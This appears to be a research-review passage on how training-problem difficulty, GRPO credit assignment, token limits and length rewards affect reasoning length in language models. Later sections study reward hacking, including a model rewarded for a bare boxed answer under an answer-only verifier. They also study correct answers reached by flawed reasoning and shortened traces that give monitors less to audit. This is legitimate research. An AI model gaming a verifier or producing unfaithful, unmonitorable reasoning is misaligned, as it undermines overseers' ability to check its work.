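Under PPO, a problem the model never solves still provides a training signal, because every response gets a negative reward. Under GRPO, it produces only zero-variance groups, which provide no such signal. When *Concise Reasoning* trained the 1.5B model with GRPO on four unsolvable olympiad problems, its responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model was still acting on it, and the paper suggests that short responses incur less of this penalty. That explanation is incomplete because the penalty is zero until the model has already moved. In versions of GRPO without the penalty, an unsolvable problem has no effect. The claim that unsolvable problems make reasoning longer therefore applies to PPO. Under GRPO, difficulty can affect length only if at least one response in the group succeeds.

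When a group contains successes, researchers disagree about how GRPO affects length. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this biases training towards long wrong answers. For example, in a group with one success in eight, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.38, which is −0.00038 per token if the response has 1,000 tokens and −0.000038 if it has 10,000. The same division gives each token in a short right answer more credit than each token in a long one.

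*Concise Reasoning* objects that the penalty on a longer response is also summed over more tokens. The 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty on each token but has ten times as many tokens, so the total is the same. Both calculations are correct but use different baselines. GRPO penalises long wrong answers too little relative to the plain policy gradient, which Dr. GRPO restores and which does not divide by a response's length. But the total penalty on a GRPO response does not shrink with length, whereas it does in the PPO analysis, where only the last few dozen tokens carry most of the reward.

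*Concise Reasoning* proposes another mechanism for the same effect. Wrong answers get a negative advantage, which makes every token in the response less likely, including the special token that ends it, so the model learns not to stop there. Right answers do the opposite. The proof considers one response at a time and holds every token except the last fixed. Across a group of responses, the two effects tend to offset each other. With one right answer in eight, for example, seven end tokens get an advantage of −0.38 each and one gets +2.65, which sum to zero apart from rounding. To explain why training favors short right answers over long ones, the paper relies on the same division by length that it had said others misread.

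Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, also conclude that low accuracy pushes towards longer responses and high accuracy towards shorter ones, but that the effect in GRPO is small because right and wrong answers roughly balance. The experiments suggest that it depends on the model:

- In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a 1.5B base model trained with GRPO kept writing longer responses after its reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and substantially shortened wrong answers. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison changes two things at once.
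- Nohara and colleagues found that GRPO's division left wrong answers much longer than right ones on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They did not see the same imbalance on a 1.5B model that already wrote long reasoning, where responses to the same problem varied much less in length.
- In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, *R²PO* (2026) reports that GRPO raised the average wrong answer from 281 to 295 tokens and left right answers at 212.

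Changing the average does not remove the problem. Some developers divide by the total number of tokens in the group, as *DAPO* does. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that this gives wrong answers more total weight whenever they are longer than right ones, and that averaging within each response first gives a 200-token answer the same weight as a 20,000-token one. Dr. GRPO reduces the length bias but makes updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

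### Does a length-blind reward make overthinking inevitable?

Zhai and colleagues argue instead that the reward itself causes overthinking, whatever the algorithm or the training data, including its mix of difficulty. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so ten extra pages of checking don't lower it. They claim to prove that, under any such reward, the best possible policy has an infinite expected reasoning time.

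In their simple account of reasoning, a problem requires K successful steps. At each moment the model can attempt a step, idle, or stop and answer, and it chooses based on everything that has happened so far. Each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, which is strictly between 0 and 1 and is the chance of success on one step, not a pass rate. The reward is 1 if the model has made at least K successful steps when it stops. Their theorem is that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal.

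According to the proof, any policy with a finite expected length must sometimes stop with fewer than K successes. A policy that continues in those cases always succeeds eventually, so the first policy cannot be optimal.

The better policy, however, can also have a finite expected length. Suppose K is 3 and p is 0.5. A model that attempts steps until its third success needs six attempts on average and always gets the reward. In general, the average is K/p attempts. This policy is optimal and has a finite expected length, which contradicts the theorem. The error is treating the number of attempts as independent of their results, when a policy can stop because it has succeeded.

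The theorem does hold if the model can't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, because stopping at any point then leaves some chance of failure. But the optimal policy in that case never stops, so it never answers. Real models can distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. When an answer is uncertain, a reward that ignores length favors checking again for even a tiny gain in accuracy. It also scores a 10-step solution the same as a 1,000-step one with the same answer. Such a reward therefore allows overthinking and can encourage it, but doesn't require it.

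Even a correct version of the theorem would not rule out an effect of the difficulty mix, because the theorem describes the best policy, while difficulty affects the updates that move an AI model towards it. The time needed to reach an answer in the theorem's mathematical model, K/p, also grows with difficulty. In the AIME experiments in *Concise Reasoning*, rewards depended only on correctness and format, and responses got shorter, so rewards that ignore length do not necessarily lengthen reasoning.

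Zhai and colleagues' measurements are more persuasive than their theorem. They found a large share of removable steps in all four models, despite different training recipes, so no single difficulty mix is likely to be the whole cause. The removable share also depends on the difficulty of the problem being solved. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 71.5% on the easiest level of MATH-500 to 58.9% on the hardest, and for a 7B model distilled from it, from 73.1% to 46.1%. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps to reach a recoverable answer at the easiest level and 19 at the hardest. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not predict this pattern.

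### Reasoning after the answer has appeared

To study how training could produce this surplus, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. They scanned each trace sentence by sentence for the first point where a program could extract the correct answer. As accuracy rose, words associated with checking became more common both before and after that point. Checking before the answer may help the model find it, but checking afterwards is often redundant. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) also report that reflection mostly confirms an answer and rarely changes it.

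Wei and colleagues attribute the growth to the way GRPO assigns credit. Suppose a correct rollout on the divisor question reaches 24 after 200 tokens, then checks the answer three times and ends at 800 tokens. If 6 of the 16 rollouts succeed, all 800 tokens get the same advantage of +1.29. The 600 tokens of checking therefore get the same credit as the factorisation, although they did not produce the answer.

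This alone would not make checking more common, because unsuccessful rollouts contain checking too, and their tokens get negative credit. Checking spreads only if it occurs more often in successful rollouts. Wei and colleagues found that early in training, successful rollouts repeated their answer slightly more often than unsuccessful rollouts on the same problem. A model that has found a correct answer may simply be more likely to restate it. Each update can then widen the difference.

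To weaken this link, they edited successful rollouts during training. Their program cut the reasoning shortly after the answer appeared, had the model write its final response from there, and ranked the edited version above the original. Both versions shared the part before the cut, and the program protected that part from the original's lower score. Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning fell to 72% of its original length, and its accuracy went from 71.8% to 72.3%. Most of the reduction was in the reasoning that followed the answer. With an ordinary length penalty, the reasoning stayed at 98% of its original length.

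The edit shows that training can remove much of this text with little loss of performance, but it does not prove that whole-response credit caused it. Plain GRPO slightly shortened the responses of the three models in this comparison, to between 91% and 98% of their original length. These models already reasoned at length, whereas the growth in checking appeared in the base model, which had not yet learned to do so.

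Difficulty could affect this process in two opposing ways. On a hard problem, a lone correct rollout gets a large advantage, which also reinforces any checking it contains. But hard problems leave less room for such checking, because the model reaches the answer later. On easy problems, the model reaches the answer early, which leaves more surplus text to reinforce, but each rollout gets less credit because most are correct. GRPO also divides by length, so each token in a shorter correct rollout gets more credit, which could reduce the surplus. Wei and colleagues trained on a single set of mathematics problems, so their results cannot show which effect is stronger.

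### How much of the growth difficulty can explain

Some changes in length have nothing to do with difficulty. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two batch settings. When they generated responses to 512 problems at a time and made several updates from them, responses got shorter and accuracy fell. With 64 problems and one update, responses got longer and accuracy held. Liu and colleagues changed only the loss function when training a 7B model that handles images and text. Its responses got longer under GRPO but shorter under GSPO, a variant that limits updates by whole responses instead of single tokens.

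The choice of problems can also reverse the trend. With GSPO and a dataset of visual and scientific questions, the same model's responses became much shorter. When Liu and colleagues added competition mathematics problems, responses grew longer. They attribute this to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics requires, which is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in subject and format.

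The timing of the growth counts against the idea that wrong answers drive most of it. A model makes most of its mistakes early in training, so if the idea were right, responses should lengthen first and shorten later. Hu and colleagues describe the opposite order in the studies they survey. Responses first shrink as the model picks up basic skills, then lengthen as it learns to plan and connect them. R1-Zero's responses also kept growing as its pass rate on the AIME rose. Problems that remained unsolved could have sustained some of that growth under PPO, but not under GRPO, which DeepSeek used.

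Problem difficulty best explains the length of the reasoning before the answer. Harder problems need more steps, so their successful rollouts are longer, and training makes those rollouts more likely. Difficulty can also explain some of the extra length in wrong answers, most clearly under PPO with many unsolved problems. It can also explain why responses then get shorter when a model trains on problems it can sometimes solve. It explains much less of the checking after the answer. A reward that ignores length does not penalize this checking at any level of difficulty, and assigning credit to the whole response can reinforce it whenever it appears in a successful rollout.

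## What happens when easy problems are kept in the mix

Filters that remove easy problems also remove most of the short solutions from training. Bounhar and colleagues argue that this is one reason reasoning models become wordy. The remaining problems need long chains of reasoning, so most rewarded responses are long, and the model starts to write at length on everything. They propose keeping moderately easy problems and giving them extra weight, which should limit response length without an explicit penalty.

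### How easy problems could shorten reasoning

GRPO only compares responses to the same problem, so a 2,000-token success on an easy problem is never compared with a 12,000-token success on a hard one. A general tendency towards long or short responses can spread between problems only indirectly, through the parameters the model uses for all of them.

An update scales with the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which is about one and a half times as large for a problem with a pass rate of 0.3 as for one with a pass rate of 0.9. Bounhar and colleagues conclude that easy problems dominate the training signal, but they base this on the average reward over the dataset. Each problem contributes its pass rate to that average, so the easier problem contributes three times as much.

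They also argue from information theory that, on average, an extra token cannot increase the uncertainty about the final answer, so a model could become more certain just by writing more. The first claim is correct, but a model earns no reward for adding meaningless tokens, which leave the uncertainty unchanged, or for becoming more certain of a wrong answer.

*Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more convincing mechanism. Once a model solves an easy problem in every rollout, that problem no longer provides a training signal that could preserve its short solution. Updates from harder problems still change the shared parameters, which can make responses to the easy problem longer. If this is right, easy problems that the model sometimes fails could counteract the lengthening, because they still provide a training signal.

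### Half the length, at a small cost in accuracy

Bounhar and colleagues tested their idea on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length. They left out problems that the model solved on all 16 trial attempts, kept those it never solved, and skewed the rest towards high pass rates, so the "easy" problems in this experiment are ones the model usually but not always solves. They then trained the model on this set with GRPO for 1,050 steps, limiting each response to 16,384 tokens.

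A second stage of 255 steps used about 14,500 harder problems under the same limit. To select them, Bounhar and colleagues tested the model on sample problems from each area of mathematics. In each area, they found the lowest difficulty level at which the model solved fewer than 75% of the samples, and kept problems at that level and above. After training, they tested all three versions of the model with a higher limit of about 42,000 tokens.

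| Benchmark | Accuracy (%): start → stage 1 → stage 2 | Average tokens: start → stage 1 → stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Hard (olympiad mathematics) | 4.6 → 35.8 → 47.4 | 29,642 → 12,380 → 11,612 |
| AIME 2025 | 73.3 → 60.0 → 70.0 | 21,090 → 10,604 → 9,368 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 67.2 → 63.6 → 70.2 | 8,882 → 6,926 → 6,290 |
| MATH-500 | 97.6 → 95.0 → 95.2 | 5,466 → 3,575 → 3,162 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 38.6 → 39.9 → 39.5 | 2,074 → 2,013 → 1,950 |
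| GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | 89.1 → 89.2 → 89.0 | 1,792 → 2,124 → 1,893 |
| Average | 61.7 → 63.9 → 68.6 | 11,491 → 6,270 → 5,712 |

Average response length fell by half. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the model lost four correct answers in the first stage and regained three of them in the second, so these differences could easily be noise.

The rise in average accuracy comes entirely from Omni-Hard. Across the other five benchmarks, the average fell from 73.1% to 69.6%, then rose to 72.8%. The model initially scored 4.6% on Omni-Hard, probably more because it left answers unfinished than because it couldn't solve the problems. It wrote nearly 30,000 tokens per problem, while SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model that did much worse on the AIME, scored 35%.

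On GSM-Plus, responses were 19% longer than the starting model's after the first stage and still 6% longer after the second. Bounhar and colleagues suggest that such simple problems leave little to compress. But if easy training problems taught the model to be brief, the effect should be clearest on easy test problems. Instead, the largest cuts came where the starting model wrote the most, which is much the same pattern a token limit would produce. Responses shortened by 61% on Omni-Hard and 56% on the AIME, compared with 6% on IFEval.

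### Easy problems or the token limit?

A cut-off acts as a length penalty, although Bounhar and colleagues describe the shortening as happening without one. A response that would have reached the right answer at 17,000 tokens is cut off and gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) shows formally that truncation is a special case of a length reward.

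At the start of training, the 16,000-token limit cut off more than 15% of responses. Under that limit, the starting model scored about 33% on AIME 2025, less than half its score under the longer limit. Training raised the score under the short limit to about 70%, and much of that gain could have come from learning to finish within the limit. The limit also affects hard problems, because a rollout can succeed only if it fits.

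Separating the two causes would require a second run with the same limit and an ordinary mix of problems, which Bounhar and colleagues do not report. Other experiments come closer to isolating each cause.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, tested the token limit by itself. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with plain GRPO on about 40,000 competition problems, with a 4,000-token limit, no length reward and no deliberate skew towards easy problems. Average length on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 5,118 to 3,775 tokens, while accuracy rose from 52.4% to 53.6%. Those figures come from a checkpoint chosen for its balance of accuracy and length. Later in training, accuracy became unstable and declined. A likely reason is that the limit penalises sound reasoning that is cut off before it finishes. When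 they cut the starting model's 8,000-token responses to 4,000, about 29% of the correct ones failed the check, mostly because they had lost only the boxed answer or the closing steps.

Wan and colleagues come closest to running the missing control. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice with a limit of 4,096 tokens, once on a full mix of mathematics problems and once only on problems that the starting model had solved in at most four of eight attempts. They tracked responses to five sets of test problems that the model already solved, chosen at different points in training. Their measure, the "length-scaling tax", is the percentage by which responses exceed the shortest average length that the full-mix run reached on the same problems while still solving them.

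After 400 steps, the tax was 40–45% with the full mix and 50–58% with hard problems only, while overall accuracy had risen by 11.8 points in both runs. Responses in the hard-only run were 7–9% longer than in the full-mix run, so easy problems slowed the growth in length slightly but did not stop it. Doubling the token limit had a larger effect. By step 240, responses were 18–20% longer on four of the five sets and 4% longer on the fifth, although the run with the doubled limit began to collapse soon afterwards.

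Wan and colleagues' experiment wasn't a replication, because it used an ordinary mix of problems, without extra weight on easy ones, and a base model that had not yet learned to write long reasoning. The different starting model may explain why responses grew under a tight token limit in their experiment but shrank in Bounhar and colleagues', since a limit shortens responses only when many of them reach it. Together, the experiments suggest that the token limit caused most of the halving in reasoning length and that the easy problems contributed somewhat.

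There is little evidence from larger models. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, reports that 67.6% of the mathematics problems could be solved within 4,000 tokens. Keeping this natural distribution, with its large share of easy problems, did not improve training. The developers shortened the model's reasoning by other means, including trimming repeated checks from its traces and training the base model on the trimmed versions.

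### Setting length by difficulty

Developers can make the reward for length depend on each problem's pass rate, instead of relying on the mix. In the simplest version, long answers are penalized less on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) does this with a penalty that applies only as a response nears the maximum length. *DLER* (2025) lowers the cut-off for easy questions and raises it for hard ones, and reports further reductions in length of 15% for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 11% for those with 7 billion.

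*CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for length according to how often the model solves a problem, without setting a target length. If the model solves a problem in more than 75% of rollouts, correct answers lose up to a fifth of their reward for being long compared with the rest of the group. If it solves the problem in fewer than 25%, correct answers gain up to a fifth for being long. Between those thresholds, length has no effect. Wrong answers always get zero. The penalty for long answers gives fully solved problems a training signal again, because shorter rollouts score higher.

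In difficulty-differentiated policy optimisation (DDPO), which Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose in *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, the target length for an answer is the average length of correct answers to problems in the batch with the same pass rate. Suppose the maximum length is 12,800 tokens, the model solves a problem in 8 of 10 rollouts, and correct answers at that pass rate average 3,000 tokens. A correct answer of 5,560 tokens exceeds the target by 2,560, or 0.2 of the maximum. DDPO multiplies this fraction by the pass rate and subtracts the result from a reward of 1, leaving 0.84. Below a threshold pass rate, such as 0.4, DDPO adds the result instead, so longer answers earn a bonus, up to a cap on length.

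That bonus also goes to wrong answers. If the model never solves a problem, the rewards for its rollouts differ only because of length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even small differences in length into advantages as large as those that separate right answers from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues want this effect because they found that models wrote less on problems they never solved than on those they occasionally solved, which they interpret as overconfidence. Wu and colleagues found that rewarding length on wrong answers made responses longer but not more accurate.

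He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, question whether difficulty should determine if responses are made longer or shorter. They sampled 64 responses per question from models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and found that accuracy depended on length mainly for questions with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75, the range where CODA does not adjust length. This result is partly built into the grouping, because a model that gets a question right 95% of the time has little room for its accuracy to vary with length.

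Their method, CARE, sorts the 16 rollouts for each question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. Every rollout loses reward in proportion to its length if the shorter half is more accurate, and gains reward in proportion to its length if the longer half is. If the halves tie, length has no effect. The comparison is noisy. When He and colleagues repeated it for the 4-billion-parameter model with 8 of the 16 rollouts, the result matched that of the full group only 74% of the time, excluding cases where the full group tied. The length term can also be as large as the reward for correctness, so when CARE favours longer answers, a wrong answer that fills the length limit scores 1, about the same as a very short correct one.

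All three methods improved on plain GRPO in their own tests. The benchmarks differ, so each row is comparable only with its own baseline.

| Method | Model size | Accuracy (%): GRPO → method | Average tokens: GRPO → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA | 4B | 62.7 → 63.2 | 4,128 → 3,276 |
| CODA | 8B | 65.5 → 65.6 | 3,546 → 2,982 |
| DDPO | 4B | 66.5 → 68.0 | 7,370 → 5,866 |
| DDPO | 8B | 68.6 → 69.2 | 7,416 → 5,970 |
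| CARE | 4B | 54.8 → 57.4 | 7,767 → 6,907 |
| CARE | 8B | 58.6 → 59.6 | 8,371 → 7,707 |

At 4 billion parameters, all three methods also shortened answers on AIME problems, even though each can reward longer reasoning. In the CARE experiments, most of the reduction came from plain GRPO, without CARE's additions. The untrained 4B model averaged 11,078 tokens, and plain GRPO with a 6,144-token limit reduced that to 7,767. The training problems were also mostly easy for a model of that size, so the token limit, the easy problems, or both could have shortened the answers, as in the experiment by Bounhar and colleagues.

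Adjusting for difficulty does not always help. He and colleagues also tested DAST, an earlier method that gives each problem a token budget based on its difficulty. On the 4B model, it lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 44.1% and made responses slightly longer. In *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model gets a bonus for correct answers. The bonus shrinks as the response gets longer, and it shrinks faster on problems with a high pass rate. The model's responses fell from 14,195 to 10,236 tokens on the 2024 AIME but grew from 590 to 1,052 on the easier GSM-Plus. Accuracy rose on both, so the extra text on GSM-Plus may have been useful.

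When a model reliably solves a problem, Wan and colleagues train it to match a running average of its own earlier versions, which gave shorter answers. They keep the usual reward for other problems and do not reward length. The method reduced the length-scaling tax from 19.0% to −3.7% on single-turn reasoning tasks, with similar or better accuracy.

### What a shorter trace leaves for an auditor

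An auditor of the model trained by Bounhar and colleagues would have half as much to read. They did not examine what the missing half contained. The loss would be small if it was only repeated checks after the answer, but could be large if it included a discarded approach or the real reason for a choice.

Some of these rewards can remove nearly all the reasoning. With CODA, the 4B model's responses to commonsense questions fell from 492 tokens to 42, while accuracy rose slightly. *When2Think* gives its full bonus to correct answers with no written reasoning. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with a length-based reward, which kept rising as the model's responses shrank, until the model was producing memorised answers. In such cases, a monitor that reads only the trace has very little reasoning to check.

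Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured faithfulness after training of this kind. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using a fixed token limit, a target length stated in the prompt, or a reward for being shorter than other rollouts. They then tested whether a trace helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a similar question, such as whether a patient with slightly different risk factors has diabetes. The score is the share of the second model's errors that the trace eliminates. For example, if the trace raises the second model's accuracy from 64% to 78%, it eliminates 14 of 36 points of error, or about 39%.

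This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training method. The fixed limit, which is closest to what Bounhar and colleagues used, lowered the score least. It shortened traces by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B with almost no change in the score, but on Qwen3-4B-Thinking the score fell from 32.7% to 29.0%.

The decline came mainly from inconsistent answers, not missing steps. After training, the models more often answered the same question differently when asked again, and no trace can fully predict an inconsistent model's answers. In most of the cases where the score fell, Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute more than half of the loss to this inconsistency. Across all 15 combinations, changes in the score followed changes in consistency much more closely than changes in length. Monitors could still usually detect outside influences on an answer, except after the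 heaviest compression.

A token count is therefore a poor measure of how much information an auditor has lost. These experiments varied the pressure on trace length but kept the training problems the same, so they don't show whether adding easy problems makes a trace more or less faithful.

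## What models learn from problems they rarely solve

GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, whether the rollout contains a proof or a lucky guess. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* studies the effects by training models separately on easy, medium and hard problems and comparing their scores and internal activity.

### Easy, medium and hard problems compared

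The researchers sampled eight rollouts from the untrained model for each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. They called a problem easy if all eight succeeded, hard if none did, and medium otherwise. They then trained the model on each group with GRPO, again with eight rollouts per problem. The untrained model may be able to solve some hard problems occasionally, since eight attempts can miss a rare success.

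| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Full dataset | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Medium problems helped most and hard ones least. In a separate comparison on the Qwen models, adding the hard problems to the easy and medium ones made the results worse. The "medium" row may show the same comparison, because the study also defines medium as any problem solved at least once, which would include the easy ones.

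The medium-difficulty set's lead over the full dataset is too small to rely on, because one more correct answer on the 2024 AIME would add 0.67 to the average, more than the whole lead at 1.5 billion parameters. The harm from training on hard problems is clearer, at least for the larger Qwen model. When the researchers tightened the definition of hard from one failed attempt to two, four and eight in a row, that model's average fell from 42.0 to 39.2, 37.7 and 35.5. No training set raised the DeepSeek model's score above its untrained level.

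### Training on a single problem

To see the effect of individual problems, the researchers picked ten from each group and trained the 1.5B model on one problem at a time. The untrained model averaged 31.1 in this comparison.

| Problem group | Pass rate at the start | Mean score after training | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70 to 0.88 | 35.1 | 33.4, 36.2 |
| Medium | 0.59 to 0.81 | 35.5 | 33.9, 37.6 |
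| Hard | 0.00 to 0.43 | 32.6 | 26.0, 39.8 |

Training on any of the easy or medium problems improved the model. On three of the hard problems, the model never earned a reward, and its final score was close to the untrained model's. On six other hard problems, its pass rate rose from at most 0.02 to nearly 1. The final scores after training on those six ranged from 26.0 to 35.5, and two were below the untrained model's.

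The remaining hard problem produced the best score of all thirty runs, 39.8, higher than the score from training on the full dataset. But its pass rate was 0.43 at the start of the run. A model with that pass rate would fail the problem eight times in a row only about 1% of the time, so it was probably a medium problem labeled hard by chance. Without that run, the hard runs average 31.8.

The researchers also tracked the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. In the runs they plotted, one from each group, the model reached a high reward on the hard problem only after moving much further. Some of that extra movement is unavoidable, because raising a pass rate from p to 1 requires a divergence of at least ln(1/p) on that problem. This minimum is 0.22 for a pass rate of 0.8 and 3.9 for 0.02. A large move is so not in itself evidence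 of bad learning, but it gives training more scope to disturb other abilities.

### A boxed answer with no working

In one of the harmful hard problems, the model must find an angle in a figure with two parallel lines, a right angle and an angle of 130°. The solution should use all three facts. The rewarded rollout contains only the boxed answer, 40. It gets the full reward because the verifier checks only the number in the box.

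When the researchers trained the 1.5B model on this problem alone, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 in 58 steps. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on the AMC benchmark, because the model had learned to skip written reasoning even on problems where it needed it. Most of the shortening came in the first 20 steps, before accuracy dropped, so the researchers suggest monitoring response length as an early warning. The danger is smaller in ordinary training, where a model that gave answers without reasoning would lose reward on many other problems.

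Some problems are hard only because the answer key is wrong. In one, the task is to find how much Henry spends on pills over 14 days. The correct total is $574, but the key has $41, the cost for a single day, so a model gets full reward for forgetting to multiply by 14 and none for the correct answer. A developer who collects problems that a model never solves will also collect errors like this one.

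### What changes inside the model

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity at each token into a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as equals signs or words that signal deduction, so researchers can track which ones training strengthens.

The sample-difficulty study used a variant that encourages some features to stay stable across neighbouring tokens, with a dictionary of 24,576 features. The researchers gave each feature a score for how selectively it responds to a fixed list of reasoning words, then tracked the scores during training on single problems:

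- Easy problems strengthened features for direct calculation, such as one that responds to the equals sign in "4 · 2 = 8", and another that responds to "There" in "There are 9 such numbers".
- Medium problems strengthened features for the steps of a longer solution, including one for "multiplying", "substituting" and "simplifying".
- Hard problems strengthened features for connecting words such as "therefore", "so" and "is", which appear in long explanations whether or not the reasoning is valid.

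The study concludes that hard problems can teach a model to write text that looks like reasoning but contains little of it. *Agon* (2026) offers a possible explanation. On a problem with a low pass rate, the easiest way to earn more reward is to fit more attempts into one trace, because every restart is another chance to reach the answer. If one attempt succeeds, training reinforces the failed ones along with it. Such padded traces would be harder to audit, which would fit Xiong and colleagues' finding that hard problems left traces less informative to a monitor.

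The feature evidence is weaker than the training scores. The study treats words that introduce conclusions as sound reasoning when training on medium problems strengthens them, but as filler when training on hard problems does. It also found 35 features that emerged only in training on the whole hard group, compared with 5 for easy and 4 for medium. Several of the 35 promote words used in proofs, such as "implies", "assume" and "necessarily", although the researchers suspect that many of the others are statistical artefacts. Hard problems may therefore teach some useful reasoning along with the filler. The feature scores depend on which words a feature responds to, so they cannot show whether the model used those words in a valid argument.

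### Rewriting hard problems backwards

If hard problems fail as training material mainly because the model almost never earns a reward on them, easier versions of them might teach what the originals cannot. The researchers tested this by giving the model the answer to a problem and asking for one of the numbers in the question.

In one original problem, a and b are the roots of x² − mx + 2 = 0, and a + 1/b and b + 1/a are the roots of x² − px + q = 0. The task is to find q, which is 9/2. A rewritten version replaces the 2 with z and gives q as 9/2, and the task is to find z. Each number in a problem yields up to two rewritten questions.

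| Training problems (1.5B model) | AMC | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 41.0 | 72.2 | 10.0 | 25.4 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Hard, original | 39.8 | 65.0 | 3.3 | 15.8 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
| Hard, rewritten | 43.4 | 68.4 | 13.3 | 26.5 | 32.7 | 36.9 |

Rewriting the hard problems raised the average score by six points, matching the score from the full dataset. But the "original" row is identical to the untrained model's scores elsewhere in the study. The study's more detailed results give 31.9 for the original hard problems and 37.6 for the full dataset, which would reduce the gain to five points and put the rewritten problems slightly behind the full dataset. Rewriting also increases the number of problems, so part of the gain could come from variety.

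A rewritten question can have correct answers that its answer key rejects. In the example, z + 2 + 1/z must equal 9/2, so both 2 and 1/2 are correct, but the key accepts only 2. The answers are also easier to guess because they are numbers from the original question, often as small as 1 or 2. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that lucky guesses contribute more to GRPO's updates when the range of possible answers is limited.

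Other researchers have found ways to use problems that are too hard to train on directly. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems a model had failed in all 64 attempts, on which plain GRPO achieved little or nothing. Rewriting them in less open-ended formats raised accuracy, and after further training the gains carried over to the original versions. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) treats a hard problem as a description of the skills a model lacks. After an intervention based on this idea, a model could solve 78 of 98 problems it had never solved before.

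In the sample-difficulty study, the researchers also rewarded the model directly for activating its reasoning features. When all eight rollouts were right or all were wrong, those with more active features earned more. A second change gave more weight to tokens followed by larger shifts in those features. Together, the two changes produced an average of 38.4, the best in the comparison. The researchers acknowledge that such a reward may favour text that only resembles reasoning, so they keep the verifier's reward whenever some rollouts are right and others wrong.

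### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The geometry shortcut is an extreme case of a common problem. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a rollout a "flawed positive" if its answer is correct but at least one step is logically invalid. A 32-billion-parameter model judged correct rollouts from three models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and found flaws in 20–40% of the rollouts. Flawed positives were most common on problems with low pass rates.

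The share of correct answers that come from unsound reasoning should rise with difficulty, because sound reasoning becomes rarer. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and unsound reasoning 5% of the time. On an easy problem where 80% of rollouts reason soundly, unsound rollouts make up about 1% of the correct answers. On a hard problem where only 2% reason soundly, unsound rollouts make up 72% of the correct answers, although each is no more likely to succeed than before.

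In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same quantities to argue that training still favours sound reasoning. They prove that if groups are large and sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the right answer, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning has a negative one. In the hard example above, the averages are about +3.5 for sound reasoning and −0.07 for unsound reasoning. The average for unsound rollouts is negative even though they receive most of the rewards, because they also receive nearly all of the penalties.

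The result has two limits that matter for hard problems. It describes an average, and a group of eight attempts will often contain only one success, reached by unsound reasoning. It also treats all unsound reasoning alike, although one shortcut can give the right answer much more often than the rest. On the geometry problem, writing 40 with no working succeeds every time, so training reinforces it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may strengthen wrong reasoning when a model's existing biases happen to give the right answer.

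The theory was tested with CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning. When only the answer has to be correct, Qwen2.5-32B catches up with its RLVR-trained version as the number of attempts grows. When the reasoning also has to be correct, the RLVR-trained version stays ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for up to 1,024 attempts. The effect was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on a benchmark with many physics problems.

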